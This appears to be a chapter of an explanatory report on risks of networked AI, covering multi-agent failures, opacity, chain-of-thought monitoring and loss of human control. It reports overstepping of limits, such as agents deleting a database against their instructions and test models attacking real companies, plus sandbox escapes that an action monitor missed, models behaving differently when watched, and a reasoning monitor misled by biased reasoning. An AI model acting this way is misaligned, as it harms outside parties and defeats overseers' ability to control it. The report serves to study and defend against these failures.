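The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 shows that individually correct steps can together cause a failure, even without AI or feedback. It began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through the internet's address system, DNS, and AWS updates DynamoDB's addresses automatically. One program regularly writes a new plan that lists the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, in separate locations, apply the plans, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

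According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but the check was out of date by the time it applied the plan. Meanwhile, a second copy had applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its old one, which the clean-up deleted because it was many versions out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in a state that the automatic updates could not repair, so engineers had to repair it manually.

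DynamoDB's disruption lasted just under three hours, but problems with other AWS services continued into the afternoon. Checking a plan before use, replacing old plans and deleting outdated ones were all sensible steps, and the outage would not have happened without an unusual delay at exactly the wrong moment. The three copies protected against failure, but having more than one also made it possible for one to overwrite another's work.

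### Teams of language-model agents

The xApps exchange commands about a limited number of settings, whereas language-model agents can send each other almost any text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two cars at a junction each wait for the other. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, perhaps by keeping prices high.

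Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can lead to these failures, including private information, feedback between systems that adapt to each other, and difficulty in making believable promises. Agents that are loyal to their owners can therefore still come into conflict if the owners' interests differ. Hammond and colleagues criticise developing and testing AI systems in isolation when they will later have to work together. The taxonomy helps identify possible dangers, but it does not measure how often they occur.

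Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues looked for such evidence in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In an early version of the study, as *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes, human experts examined the work of five systems on 150 tasks. They found 14 ways of failing. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the size of the later collection as 1,642 records from seven systems, which a language model labelled. The 14 types fall into three groups:

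| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its task or role, repeats steps or does not know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent restarts the conversation, drifts off the task or ignores another agent's contribution |
| Checking the result | Nobody checks the work, or the check misses an error |

Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer role descriptions and different ways of organising the agents, but these changes did not solve the problem. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they concluded that better models would not be enough either, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is poor. That conclusion deserves some caution, because models have improved a great deal since then and should now ignore their instructions less often. But a better model helps less when two agents have contradictory instructions, or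 when neither is responsible for the final check.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, takes a similar view of agents under one organisation's control. Interaction can make an agent's existing faults more or less common and create faults that no agent has alone. Many of these failures resemble those of human teams, and most come from unreliability. In a smaller number of failures, agents competently pursue their own goals but the combined result is harmful. The institute recommends testing in stages, increasing the possible harm only gradually.

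Agents that belong to different owners fail in other ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares their failures with Cemri and colleagues' list. Some failures on the list, such as a lost shared conversation, cannot occur because each agent keeps its own records. Other failures appear only when agents have separate owners or private information, and some behaviour that is a mistake in a team with one owner is correct between owners. For example, when a traveller's agent books a room through a hotel's agent, it should withhold the traveller's maximum budget, because the hotel's agent could use it to raise the price. A test designed for one company's team could therefore reward the wrong behaviour.

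### Whether more agents make fewer mistakes

Adding agents can also reduce errors. Suppose that three agents answer a question separately, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

If three agents each make errors 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. *The Six Sigma Agent* applies this principle, relying on repeated work and agreement between agents instead of a better single agent. But if all three agents make the same mistakes, voting does not lower the error rate.

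Discussion between agents can destroy the independence that voting needs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which differently organised groups of agents estimated the probability of future events. In one group, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and a minority that had been right gave way to the majority. In another, agents worked one after the other. Later agents did not check whether earlier ones had found real evidence, and the group gave a confident forecast without a good basis. A third group, which had to reach a consensus, drifted towards the middle of its members' estimates.

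These are individual cases, so they do not show how often each problem occurs. They do suggest that, as a precaution, each agent's answer should be collected before it can read the others'. The experiment also gives some reason to think that designers can predict a team's typical mistakes from how they organised it.

Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). On financial analysis, where agents could divide the work, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Errors also grew much more in teams whose agents worked independently than in teams with a coordinator.

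The task may therefore matter more than the number of agents. The 2016 conference ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 recorded the opinion that a network of AI systems might be more efficient than a single "monster AI". Brach del Prever and colleagues considered replacing the separate apps in mobile networks with one central controller, but rejected the idea because one program would have to choose among far too many combinations of settings in real time. So some systems cannot realistically avoid interactions altogether.

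### What integration tests can and cannot find

The conference proposed responding to unplanned links by finding the cause and, if necessary, repeating the integration tests. Its full report also records an opinion that AI systems should be tested across suppliers and countries before they enter use.

Even a fairly small system would need many such tests. Twenty components make

20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs

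and

20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 groups of three.

At one hour per test, testing every pair in a system of 20 components would take about eight days without a break, and testing every group of three would take another 47. An update to one component would then require retesting 19 pairs and 171 groups of three. If every component were updated once a month, the retesting alone would take about 3,800 hours a month, and the testers would never catch up because a month has only about 730 hours.

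These figures overstate the difficulty in one respect, because a single test can include many pairs. If each of the 20 components has two modes, such as normal and energy-saving, there are over a million combinations of modes, but eight well-chosen tests can cover all four mode combinations for every pair of components. Integration tests are therefore a practical way to find failures that depend on two components and a few known settings. Such a test would probably reveal the conflict between the burglar alarm and the care robot if it included an open window.

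Tests are much less likely to catch a failure that depends on timing. Running AWS's three copies together would not have revealed the problem unless one of them had been slow at the right moment. Testers can introduce delays, but they have to decide where and for how long. Live networks have a far wider range of conditions, but operators can't freely experiment on them because a bad combination could cut off customers.

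Components that learn may also change after passing the test. In the feedback example, a pair could pass with ab at 0.72 and become unstable months later if A gradually learned to respond more strongly. No one would have installed an update, so there would be no obvious reason to repeat the test. Even the error margin in Wadud and colleagues' rule for transmission power depends on future errors resembling past ones. An agent can change its behaviour without further training if its instructions, tools or stored notes change.

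One way to reduce the number of joint tests is to test components separately and calculate what they would do together. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues recorded how often each of two apps chose each setting when it ran alone. They then combined the two records, giving more weight to the app that acted more often. If app i acts once every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / (1/τ₁ + 1/τ₂).

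When one app acts every 2 seconds and another every 10 seconds, the faster one has a weight of 5/6 because its latest command is in force most of the time. Predictions of users' speed were close to the measured results in all three timing arrangements tested. Twenty apps would need 20 separate recordings instead of joint tests of 190 pairs.

The shortcut works for direct conflicts as long as neither app changes its behaviour much in response to the other. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that it may become less accurate when feedback between the apps is strong, which is when an operator most needs a warning. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) notes that checks before deployment depend on the quality of the recordings and models they use.

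AI systems can also resolve conflicts while they are running. In May 2016 a Japanese industry group, the Council on Competitiveness-Nippon, began a two-year project on autonomous AI systems that would adjust their behaviour by communicating and negotiating with each other. Mobile networks now use a simpler method, in which a conflict manager resolves conflicts without negotiation between the systems. Conflict managers work best when every command passes through one place and the operator has decided which outcomes to protect. A traveller's agent and a hotel's agent have no common operator, so their owners would first have to agree on a conflict manager and on what information it may access.

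## Opacification: how networked AI becomes hard to explain

Opacification is the process by which it becomes hard or impossible to find out, when linked AI systems cause harm, which system did what and why. Two of the 2016 scenarios concern it. In the first, at stage 1, a robot's poor interface makes it difficult to check why the robot acted. In the second, at stage 2, several AI systems jointly operate a robot in such a complicated way that the reasons for its actions become a black box. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 rated the first scenario as highly likely, with small damage, and the second as having medium likelihood, with large damage.

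In the interface scenario, the explanation may exist but not reach the person who needs it. For example, a care robot might stop in a corridor and show a red light. The maker's server has recorded that a floor sensor is dirty, but the nurse sees only the light. One line of text on the robot's screen would explain why it stopped. The conference wanted somebody to assess how well a robot's interface works in abnormal situations as well as in normal use, which is sensible because designers may focus mostly on normal use.

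For both scenarios, the conference recommended keeping logs and having users and developers share information regularly before anything went wrong. For the black box, it also recommended searching for a cause and repeating integration tests, as it did for unplanned links between modules.

### Why a network makes opacity more damaging

Opacity contributes to physical harm only when something else goes wrong, since a robot that always acts correctly injures nobody, even if its reasons are unknown. When a fault does occur, opacity makes it last longer and recur more often, and is one reason people intervene too late. The conference listed the same secondary risks for both scenarios, so the higher damage rating must come from the network.

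If a single robot behaves dangerously, its owner can switch it off and use another while an engineer looks for the cause. Suppose instead that all the robots in a care home depend on six linked services, and that about once a month a robot does something dangerous. With a good log, staff might identify the faulty service after the first incident. Without one, they could suspend each service in turn and wait. If another incident occurred during a suspension, they could rule out the suspended service, which would take about a month each time. On average, they would rule out two or three services before reaching the faulty one. They would then need about three months without an incident to be fairly confident, because a gap that long would occur by chance about 5% of the time even if the faulty service were still running.

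Even then, staff could draw the wrong conclusion. If the danger arises only when two services work together, suspending either one stops it, and they will blame whichever one they happened to suspend. Meanwhile, other care homes that use the same services may have the same incidents.

The conference's privacy scenarios include a more everyday example. A household robot passes on what it hears in conversation, and a drone automatically delivers related products. Unwanted goods keep arriving, and the customer has no way to correct the system. The conference proposed rules on transparency and a standard format for contact details. The standard format is modest but useful, because a customer who knows which company to contact can stop the deliveries without understanding the algorithm.

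### Sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016). One is secrecy, as when a company hides how its system works from competitors or people who might try to trick it. Another is lack of expertise, because most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and nature of learned models. A spam filter might add up small positive and negative weights for 50,000 words. Anyone with access can look up each weight, but the list does not give a reason that a person would recognise. Large language models have billions of weights, which also interact with each other.

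These sources of opacity need different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose its code, and an expert can explain the code to the court, but neither step makes a large learned model understandable.

All three sources can affect a single, unconnected AI system. Networks add further difficulties. The first is that each owner's records may have gaps, and these accumulate across owners. If three companies can each produce a usable record for 90% of their own system's decisions, and the gaps are independent, a complete trail exists for only 73% of the decisions that involve all three systems. With ten companies, the figure is 35%. A company may also have a record but refuse to share it, perhaps because it contains other customers' data.

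Components can also change through learning or updates, so a system may no longer behave as it did during the incident by the time investigators examine it. In a network, the update may come from a supplier unknown to the robot's owner.

AI systems can also exchange information in forms that people cannot read. Two models can pass each other lists of internal numbers instead of sentences, which may be faster and lose less detail. Even messages in words can become hard to understand. In 2017, when researchers at Facebook trained two negotiating programs against each other, the programs' messages drifted away from ordinary English. Today's agents mostly send each other readable text and files, so for now this is a smaller problem than the missing records. It could grow quickly if developers find that unreadable exchanges make their systems cheaper or better.

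### Tracing a failure to one agent

Finding the source of a failure is hard even with a complete record. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected logs from 127 teams of language-model agents that had failed to answer practical questions that could involve searching the web. Software had generated all the teams except Magentic-One, a more mature system with five specialised agents that engineers had designed by hand.

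The researchers defined a decisive error as a mistake without which the team would have succeeded. Suppose an agent copies the wrong date from a website at step 12, and the team gives a wrong answer at step 30. The copying mistake is decisive if the team would have succeeded with the right date. When a log contained several decisive errors, the researchers counted the earliest.

Three experts labelled 184 failures in this way. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, partly because they had to visit websites to check whether an agent had overlooked something. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these through discussion.

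Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to language models, using three methods. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the error, then split that half in the same way, and so on. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for finding the exact step. On Magentic-One's logs, the best accuracy for the step was under 9%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, were not accurate enough for practical use either.

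Small errors of judgement add up when a model searches a log for an error. Halving a log of 64 steps until one step remains takes six decisions. If each is right 80% of the time, all six are right only 26% of the time. If the model instead reads the log step by step, one false alarm ends the search. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, the model has only a 23% chance of reaching an error at step 30.

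In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), a later study of the same logs, Alva West and colleagues had the model work out whether correcting a given action would have prevented the failure. This raised accuracy in identifying the exact step to about 47% for the generated teams and 29% for Magentic-One. Current models are much stronger than those in either study and would probably do better.

The definition assumes that agents take turns and that one of them made a mistake, and better models will not remove this limitation. In the earlier example of the care robot and the burglar alarm, the robot opened a window and the alarm locked it out of the patient's room. Neither broke its own rules, so a strict search for a decisive error would find nothing. A looser search, for any action whose absence would have prevented the harm, would identify the robot's action as the error because it came first. The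 test logs were also unusually favourable, since each held a team's full conversation in one place. The black box of 2016 involves systems that may act at the same time and whose records are spread across several companies.

### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is the closest thing to a record of why a model did something. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, described monitoring it as a useful but fragile opportunity for safety. Further reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary language. Rewarding a model for good-looking reasoning could make the reasoning less honest. Rewarding only the final answer could also affect the reasoning, because the same weights often produce both.

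A model's written reasoning may be readable and still be a poor record of what caused its decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed). These measures do not cover faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects how the model really reached its answer. A planning agent might score well on both by writing a clear and complete argument for delaying a delivery, even though something else in its input had caused the decision.

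In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models still had little ability to control what their written reasoning contained. This is reassuring because a model that cannot control this text will have difficulty hiding anything from a reader.

By the end of the year, several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind this finding, add that some were weakening faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. No previously tested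 model had managed problems that would take them more than about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could solve more problems without written reasoning. Some changes in a model's design had the same effect. Later training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through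 written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for the link with text prediction. This link is awkward for developers because better prediction is one of their main goals.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one that had been trained to evade a monitor, and the reasoning of all three became more useful. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning was still intact. Developers would have to show that the method works on the largest commercial models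 and does not make them noticeably less capable.

Monitoring a model's actions can't fully replace reading its written reasoning. In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the most weakly protected version of the sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The test used a pre-release version of the model without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

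Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Investigators would then have fewer failures to explain, but each would take more work. In a network, investigators may also have no access to a model's written reasoning, because some providers give customers only a summary.

### What a log must contain

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) divides AI oversight into checking models before use, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigators depend most on logs, and an invented example with three linked systems shows what the logs need to contain.

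A pharmacy's AI service checks a patient's medicines, and a care company's planning agent tells a robot from a third company what to do. One evening, the pharmacy's service finds a possible conflict between the patient's painkiller and a new prescription, and sends the planner the word "caution". The planner takes this to mean that a nurse must approve the dose. It sends a request, and when nobody answers, it tells the robot not to bring the painkiller. The patient spends the night in pain, although each company's log shows a reasonable step.

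| What each system should record | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|
| An identifier that stays with the case in all three systems | Whether "caution", the request and "hold" concern the same dose |
| Which earlier message led to each message or action | Whether the planner held the dose because of the warning or had already decided to |
| The full content sent and received | Whether the pharmacy gave a reason that the planner ignored |
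| The versions of the model, instructions, tools and stored notes | Whether somebody had recently changed how the planner treats warnings |
| Actions, refusals and unanswered requests | Whether the planner tried to reach the nurse a second time |
| Who could approve or override the decision | Whether another nurse could have released the dose |

Recording the time of each message is useful but not enough to establish the order of messages. If two companies' clocks differ by two seconds and two messages are sent half a second apart, the recorded times cannot show which came first, but a reference in the later message to the earlier one can.

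With these records, investigators can also test an explanation. They can give the planner the same input again, but replace "caution" with "no conflict found". If the planner then releases the dose, the warning probably caused it to hold the dose the first time. This test only works if they can still run the same version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn. Many models also give varying answers to the same input. If the planner holds the dose in only 3% of reruns, investigators need about 100 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it hold the dose at least once.

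### What a log cannot show

The log cannot show why the pharmacy's model flagged a conflict between the two medicines. It contains the prescriptions the model received and the warning it produced, but the calculation between them involves a vast number of internal values. Storing those values would preserve the evidence, but people still could not read it. The model's written reasoning, if it has any, may be incomplete or misleading.

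Another limit is that the logs cover only the systems included in the arrangement. If the hospital's phone system delayed the request to the nurse but wasn't included, the three logs would show only that no answer came, and investigators might blame the nurse. Logging more systems would help in this case, but it would also give more companies access to a patient's medical details.

Even so, the joint record would show that the companies had never agreed on what "caution" meant, which was the main problem. No company could have seen this from its own log. The record also matters if the patient asks for compensation, because without it each company can plausibly blame the others. Winter (2026) argues more generally in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

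### Whether testing can replace explanation

Some critics think that demands for explanation are misplaced and that it is enough to show that a system works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. On this view, an accurate AI system that nobody can explain might be better for patients than a less accurate but explainable one.

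Testing can indeed provide strong evidence. If a system completes n independent tests without a failure, a common rule of thumb puts its failure rate below

3/n

with about 95% confidence. After 3,000 successful tests, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing all 3,000 would have been only about 5%. Nobody needs to know how the system works to make this calculation.

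The calculation does assume that the tests resemble real use and that the system stays the same. Suppose that the pharmacy service, the planner and the robot passed 3,000 tests together, but that after various updates they spend 1% of their time in combinations that nobody has tested. The tests give no upper limit for the failure rate in that 1%, so in the worst case every task there fails. The limit for the whole system becomes

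0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1 in 90. The true rate is probably much lower, but the 3,000 tests cannot establish that. A medicine avoids most of this problem because its composition stays the same after the trial, although doctors do worry about untested combinations of medicines for much the same reason.

凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored. If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in the test, so even many successful tests may be misleading.

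The 2017 guidelines recommend testing before use but do not treat it as a substitute for explanation. The Conference toward AI Network Society distinguished verification, which checks whether a system is formally consistent, from validation, which checks whether it does what people actually need. The planner in the example could pass verification because it correctly followed its rule about warnings, but fail validation because the patient did not get the painkiller.

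London's argument is strongest for a system with a narrow task and fixed components, such as a program that reads one type of X-ray. It is much weaker for a network whose parts come from different owners and change at different times. Explaining one failure in such a network can show which combination of parts to test next, which the failure rate alone cannot do. A false explanation would lead testers to the wrong combination, so they should check it by rerunning the case when they can.

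### The transparency principle and its limit

Japan's experts responded to opacity with a transparency principle for developers, which became less demanding between 2016 and 2017. In the first version, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 called for ways to record and check what AI systems do, and for openness about how they evaluate options and draw inferences. It wanted developers to avoid black-box algorithms and proposed research into translating what a model has learned into symbols that people can read. One opinion in the report was that Japan should promote open and verifiable AI internationally, to keep AI decisions from becoming a black box.

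Under the 2017 principle, developers should pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgements. The principle covers systems that might affect the life, body, freedom, privacy or property of users or other people. Developers need to do only what is reasonable given the technology and how it is used. According to a footnote, the principle is not meant to make them disclose algorithms, source code or training data, and anyone interpreting it should consider privacy and trade secrets.

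The conference was cautious because it wanted guidelines that would not favour particular technologies or overburden developers, and a strict rule against black boxes would have excluded much of the machine learning then in use.

The limit matters little when a system is opaque because of the scale of its learned model, since publishing billions of internal values would help a nurse or a judge very little. It matters more when the cause is secrecy, because it leaves much of the problem in place. Suppose the pharmacy's model gives false warnings because somebody mislabelled a medicine in its training data. Its inputs and outputs would show that the warnings were wrong, but investigators would need the training data to find the origin of the error and check for others like it. The limit would also make a poisoned model harder to detect, because its inputs and outputs look normal until somebody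 uses the attacker's phrase.

The principle also applies to each developer separately. The pharmacy, the care company and the robot maker could each make their own inputs and outputs verifiable and still use three different numbers for the same dose. The guidelines' principle of collaboration comes closer to dealing with this, because it encourages developers to share information and work towards standard data formats. However, its main aim is to help systems work together, and it does not mention a common identifier that would let investigators follow one decision through all of them.

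## Loss of human control

Loss of control here means that people cannot correct, stop or take over from an AI system in time, whether in one device or across society. This can happen even when they know what the system is doing. For example, a driver may see that a self-driving car is heading for a barrier and still not turn the wheel in time.

### The two scenarios of 2016

Two of the scenarios that ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 wrote in 2016 concern loss of control. In one, attackers take over a robot through its firmware or a fake update. The conference thought this unlikely but very damaging.

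The other scenario involves a Level 3 car, which drives itself under certain conditions but needs a driver who can take over when alerted. The car develops a fault, and the driver fails to take control because they are out of practice or the controls don't respond properly. The conference rated this as more likely but less damaging than the hijacked robot, and proposed tests and courses to maintain drivers' skills.

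These scenarios led the conference to expect small, local losses of control, such as a car that ignores its driver, long before stage 4, where the interim report of ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 had placed the risk. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier estimate, which was about a much larger event. In February 2016, the discussion paper for the first meeting of ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 had described the dangers of AI that runs wild and of a "superintelligence" that people cannot control.

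Only one of the 20 scenarios in June was set at stage 4. In it, abandoned "stray robots" band together and demand political rights, and loss of control is listed as a secondary risk. The conference never described how a local failure might grow into a loss of control across society.

### Four ways to lose control

The 2016 scenarios cover two mechanisms, and later events have made two others easier to see.

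| Mechanism | Why people cannot intervene | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker seizes control | The system obeys somebody else | A false update to a robot |
| A handover fails | The person is not ready to take over | The driver of a faulty Level 3 car |
| Events are too fast or too numerous | People are ready but cannot keep up | Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut |
| An AI system pursues its task against its operators' intent | The system takes steps that they would have forbidden | Break-ins by AI models during security tests in 2026 |

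The mechanisms call for different remedies, such as better training for drivers who might fall asleep and digital signatures to guard against false updates. When an attacker seizes control, somebody is still directing the system, so the owner's main problems are the intrusion routes described earlier and regaining control.

Several mechanisms can also act together. The agent that erased PocketOS's database disobeyed its instructions, and the deletion took only nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would probably have been too late to stop it.

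### Whether a person can take over in time

A handover works only if the person can notice the problem, understand it and act on it before the harm occurs:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < t(harm).

For a car, the real deadline comes some time before the crash, because braking takes time. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, when its system fails 150 metres from a stationary lorry. It will hit the lorry after 5.4 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s² takes about 48 metres, so the driver must start within

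(150 − 48) / 27.8 ≈ 3.7 seconds.

At 60 km/h, the driver would have about 8 seconds. A lower speed helps because the car takes longer to cover the distance and needs less of it to stop.

Bo Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene, but the averages for different groups and situations ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a device such as a phone, and faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

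In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers took to resume control without time pressure. Their 26 drivers, in a simulator at motorway speed, took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The average driver in the 129 experiments would meet the 3.7-second deadline, but a car maker also has to plan for the slowest drivers. If a faulty map made 10,000 cars return control to their drivers in the same minute and 1% of the drivers were too slow, 100 cars could crash at once.

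These experiments probably make handover look easier than it is. Most were in simulators, where people expect something to happen. Drivers can also grab the wheel before they understand what is wrong. The conference's main concern was how much skill drivers lose after years of letting the car drive, which a session of an hour or two cannot show.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can leave operators unprepared to take over. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including emergencies. Operators then get little practice, although an emergency demands more skill than normal running. They also have to watch a system that almost never fails, and people cannot keep up that kind of attention for much more than half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that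 the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

More reliable automation can still reduce the total danger, though by less than its makers might expect. For example, if a car hands control to its driver ten times a year and the driver fails 1% of the time, there are 0.1 failed handovers a year. Suppose better software cuts the handovers to one a year, but the driver, now out of practice, fails 5% of the time. Failed handovers then fall only by half, to 0.05 a year, even though the software is ten times as reliable.

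The automated system can also use up the time a person would need to intervene. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software kept changing its classification of her. It alerted the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond, however well trained.

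One solution is to make the car less dependent on the driver's response. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to stop itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. In an ordinary handover, such as one before a motorway exit, the driver has at least ten seconds to respond. This solution works as long as the car can still drive, so the 2016 scenario is harder because the car itself is faulty.

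When a person takes over from a software agent, understanding what the agent has done is usually the slowest part. If an agent asks a person to take over after 500 steps, reading the record at ten seconds a step would take about 83 minutes. That delay is acceptable if the agent is preparing a quarterly report, but too long if it is in the middle of moving money.

### Events too fast or too numerous

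On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its software, which was not AI. Staff had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an obsolete function. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

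The firm's staff were at work and had the authority to stop the trading, so they were not like a driver who is unprepared to take over. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody had acted on them. When staff did respond, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers fail in the same way as the eighth. They had 45 minutes to act, but they could not find the cause quickly enough to contain the losses.

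Agents can overwhelm a human supervisor even when each one waits for permission to act. If one supervisor oversees 50 agents and each sends six requests an hour, the supervisor has 12 seconds for each request. If a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor can properly check only one request in five. The supervisor will have to approve the others without understanding them, which makes the approval a formality, or let the work stop.

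### The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests

The best-documented cases of AI systems acting against their operators' intent come from tests of hacking ability. Anthropic examined four of them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). ("Alignment" means that an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend.) In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret data, the "flag". The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was connected to the internet by mistake. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released models.

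Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the harmful PyPI package described earlier. It needed an email address to register an account, and it looked for a phone number so it could get one. It tried to use payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to buy the number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. It published three versions of the package, then used credentials from a computer that had installed it to get into a security company's database.

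In four runs of the same test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the test. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised its mistake.

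In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

Anthropic judged the cases more harshly as it learned more. In July, it described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it no longer took those statements at face value and had identified two problems in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

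Researchers got part of the evidence for this by restarting the models at different points in the record with altered information. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

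Anthropic also found that each model worked alone on its assigned task, did not try to hide what it had done, and showed no sign of a further goal. The company thinks this kind of misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable for break-ins, but a milder form of recklessness does occur in ordinary work, as when agents deleted customers' databases.

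People failed at the first step of the handover condition because nobody noticed. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to stop them. Anthropic did not find the January case until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed it. A second search, of about 481 million records, found no other case as serious.

Better monitoring would have helped, though not every kind. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the records, those that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to the same biased conclusion as the model, that the environment was simulated.

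Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This suggests progress, but the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these models would act on a real network.

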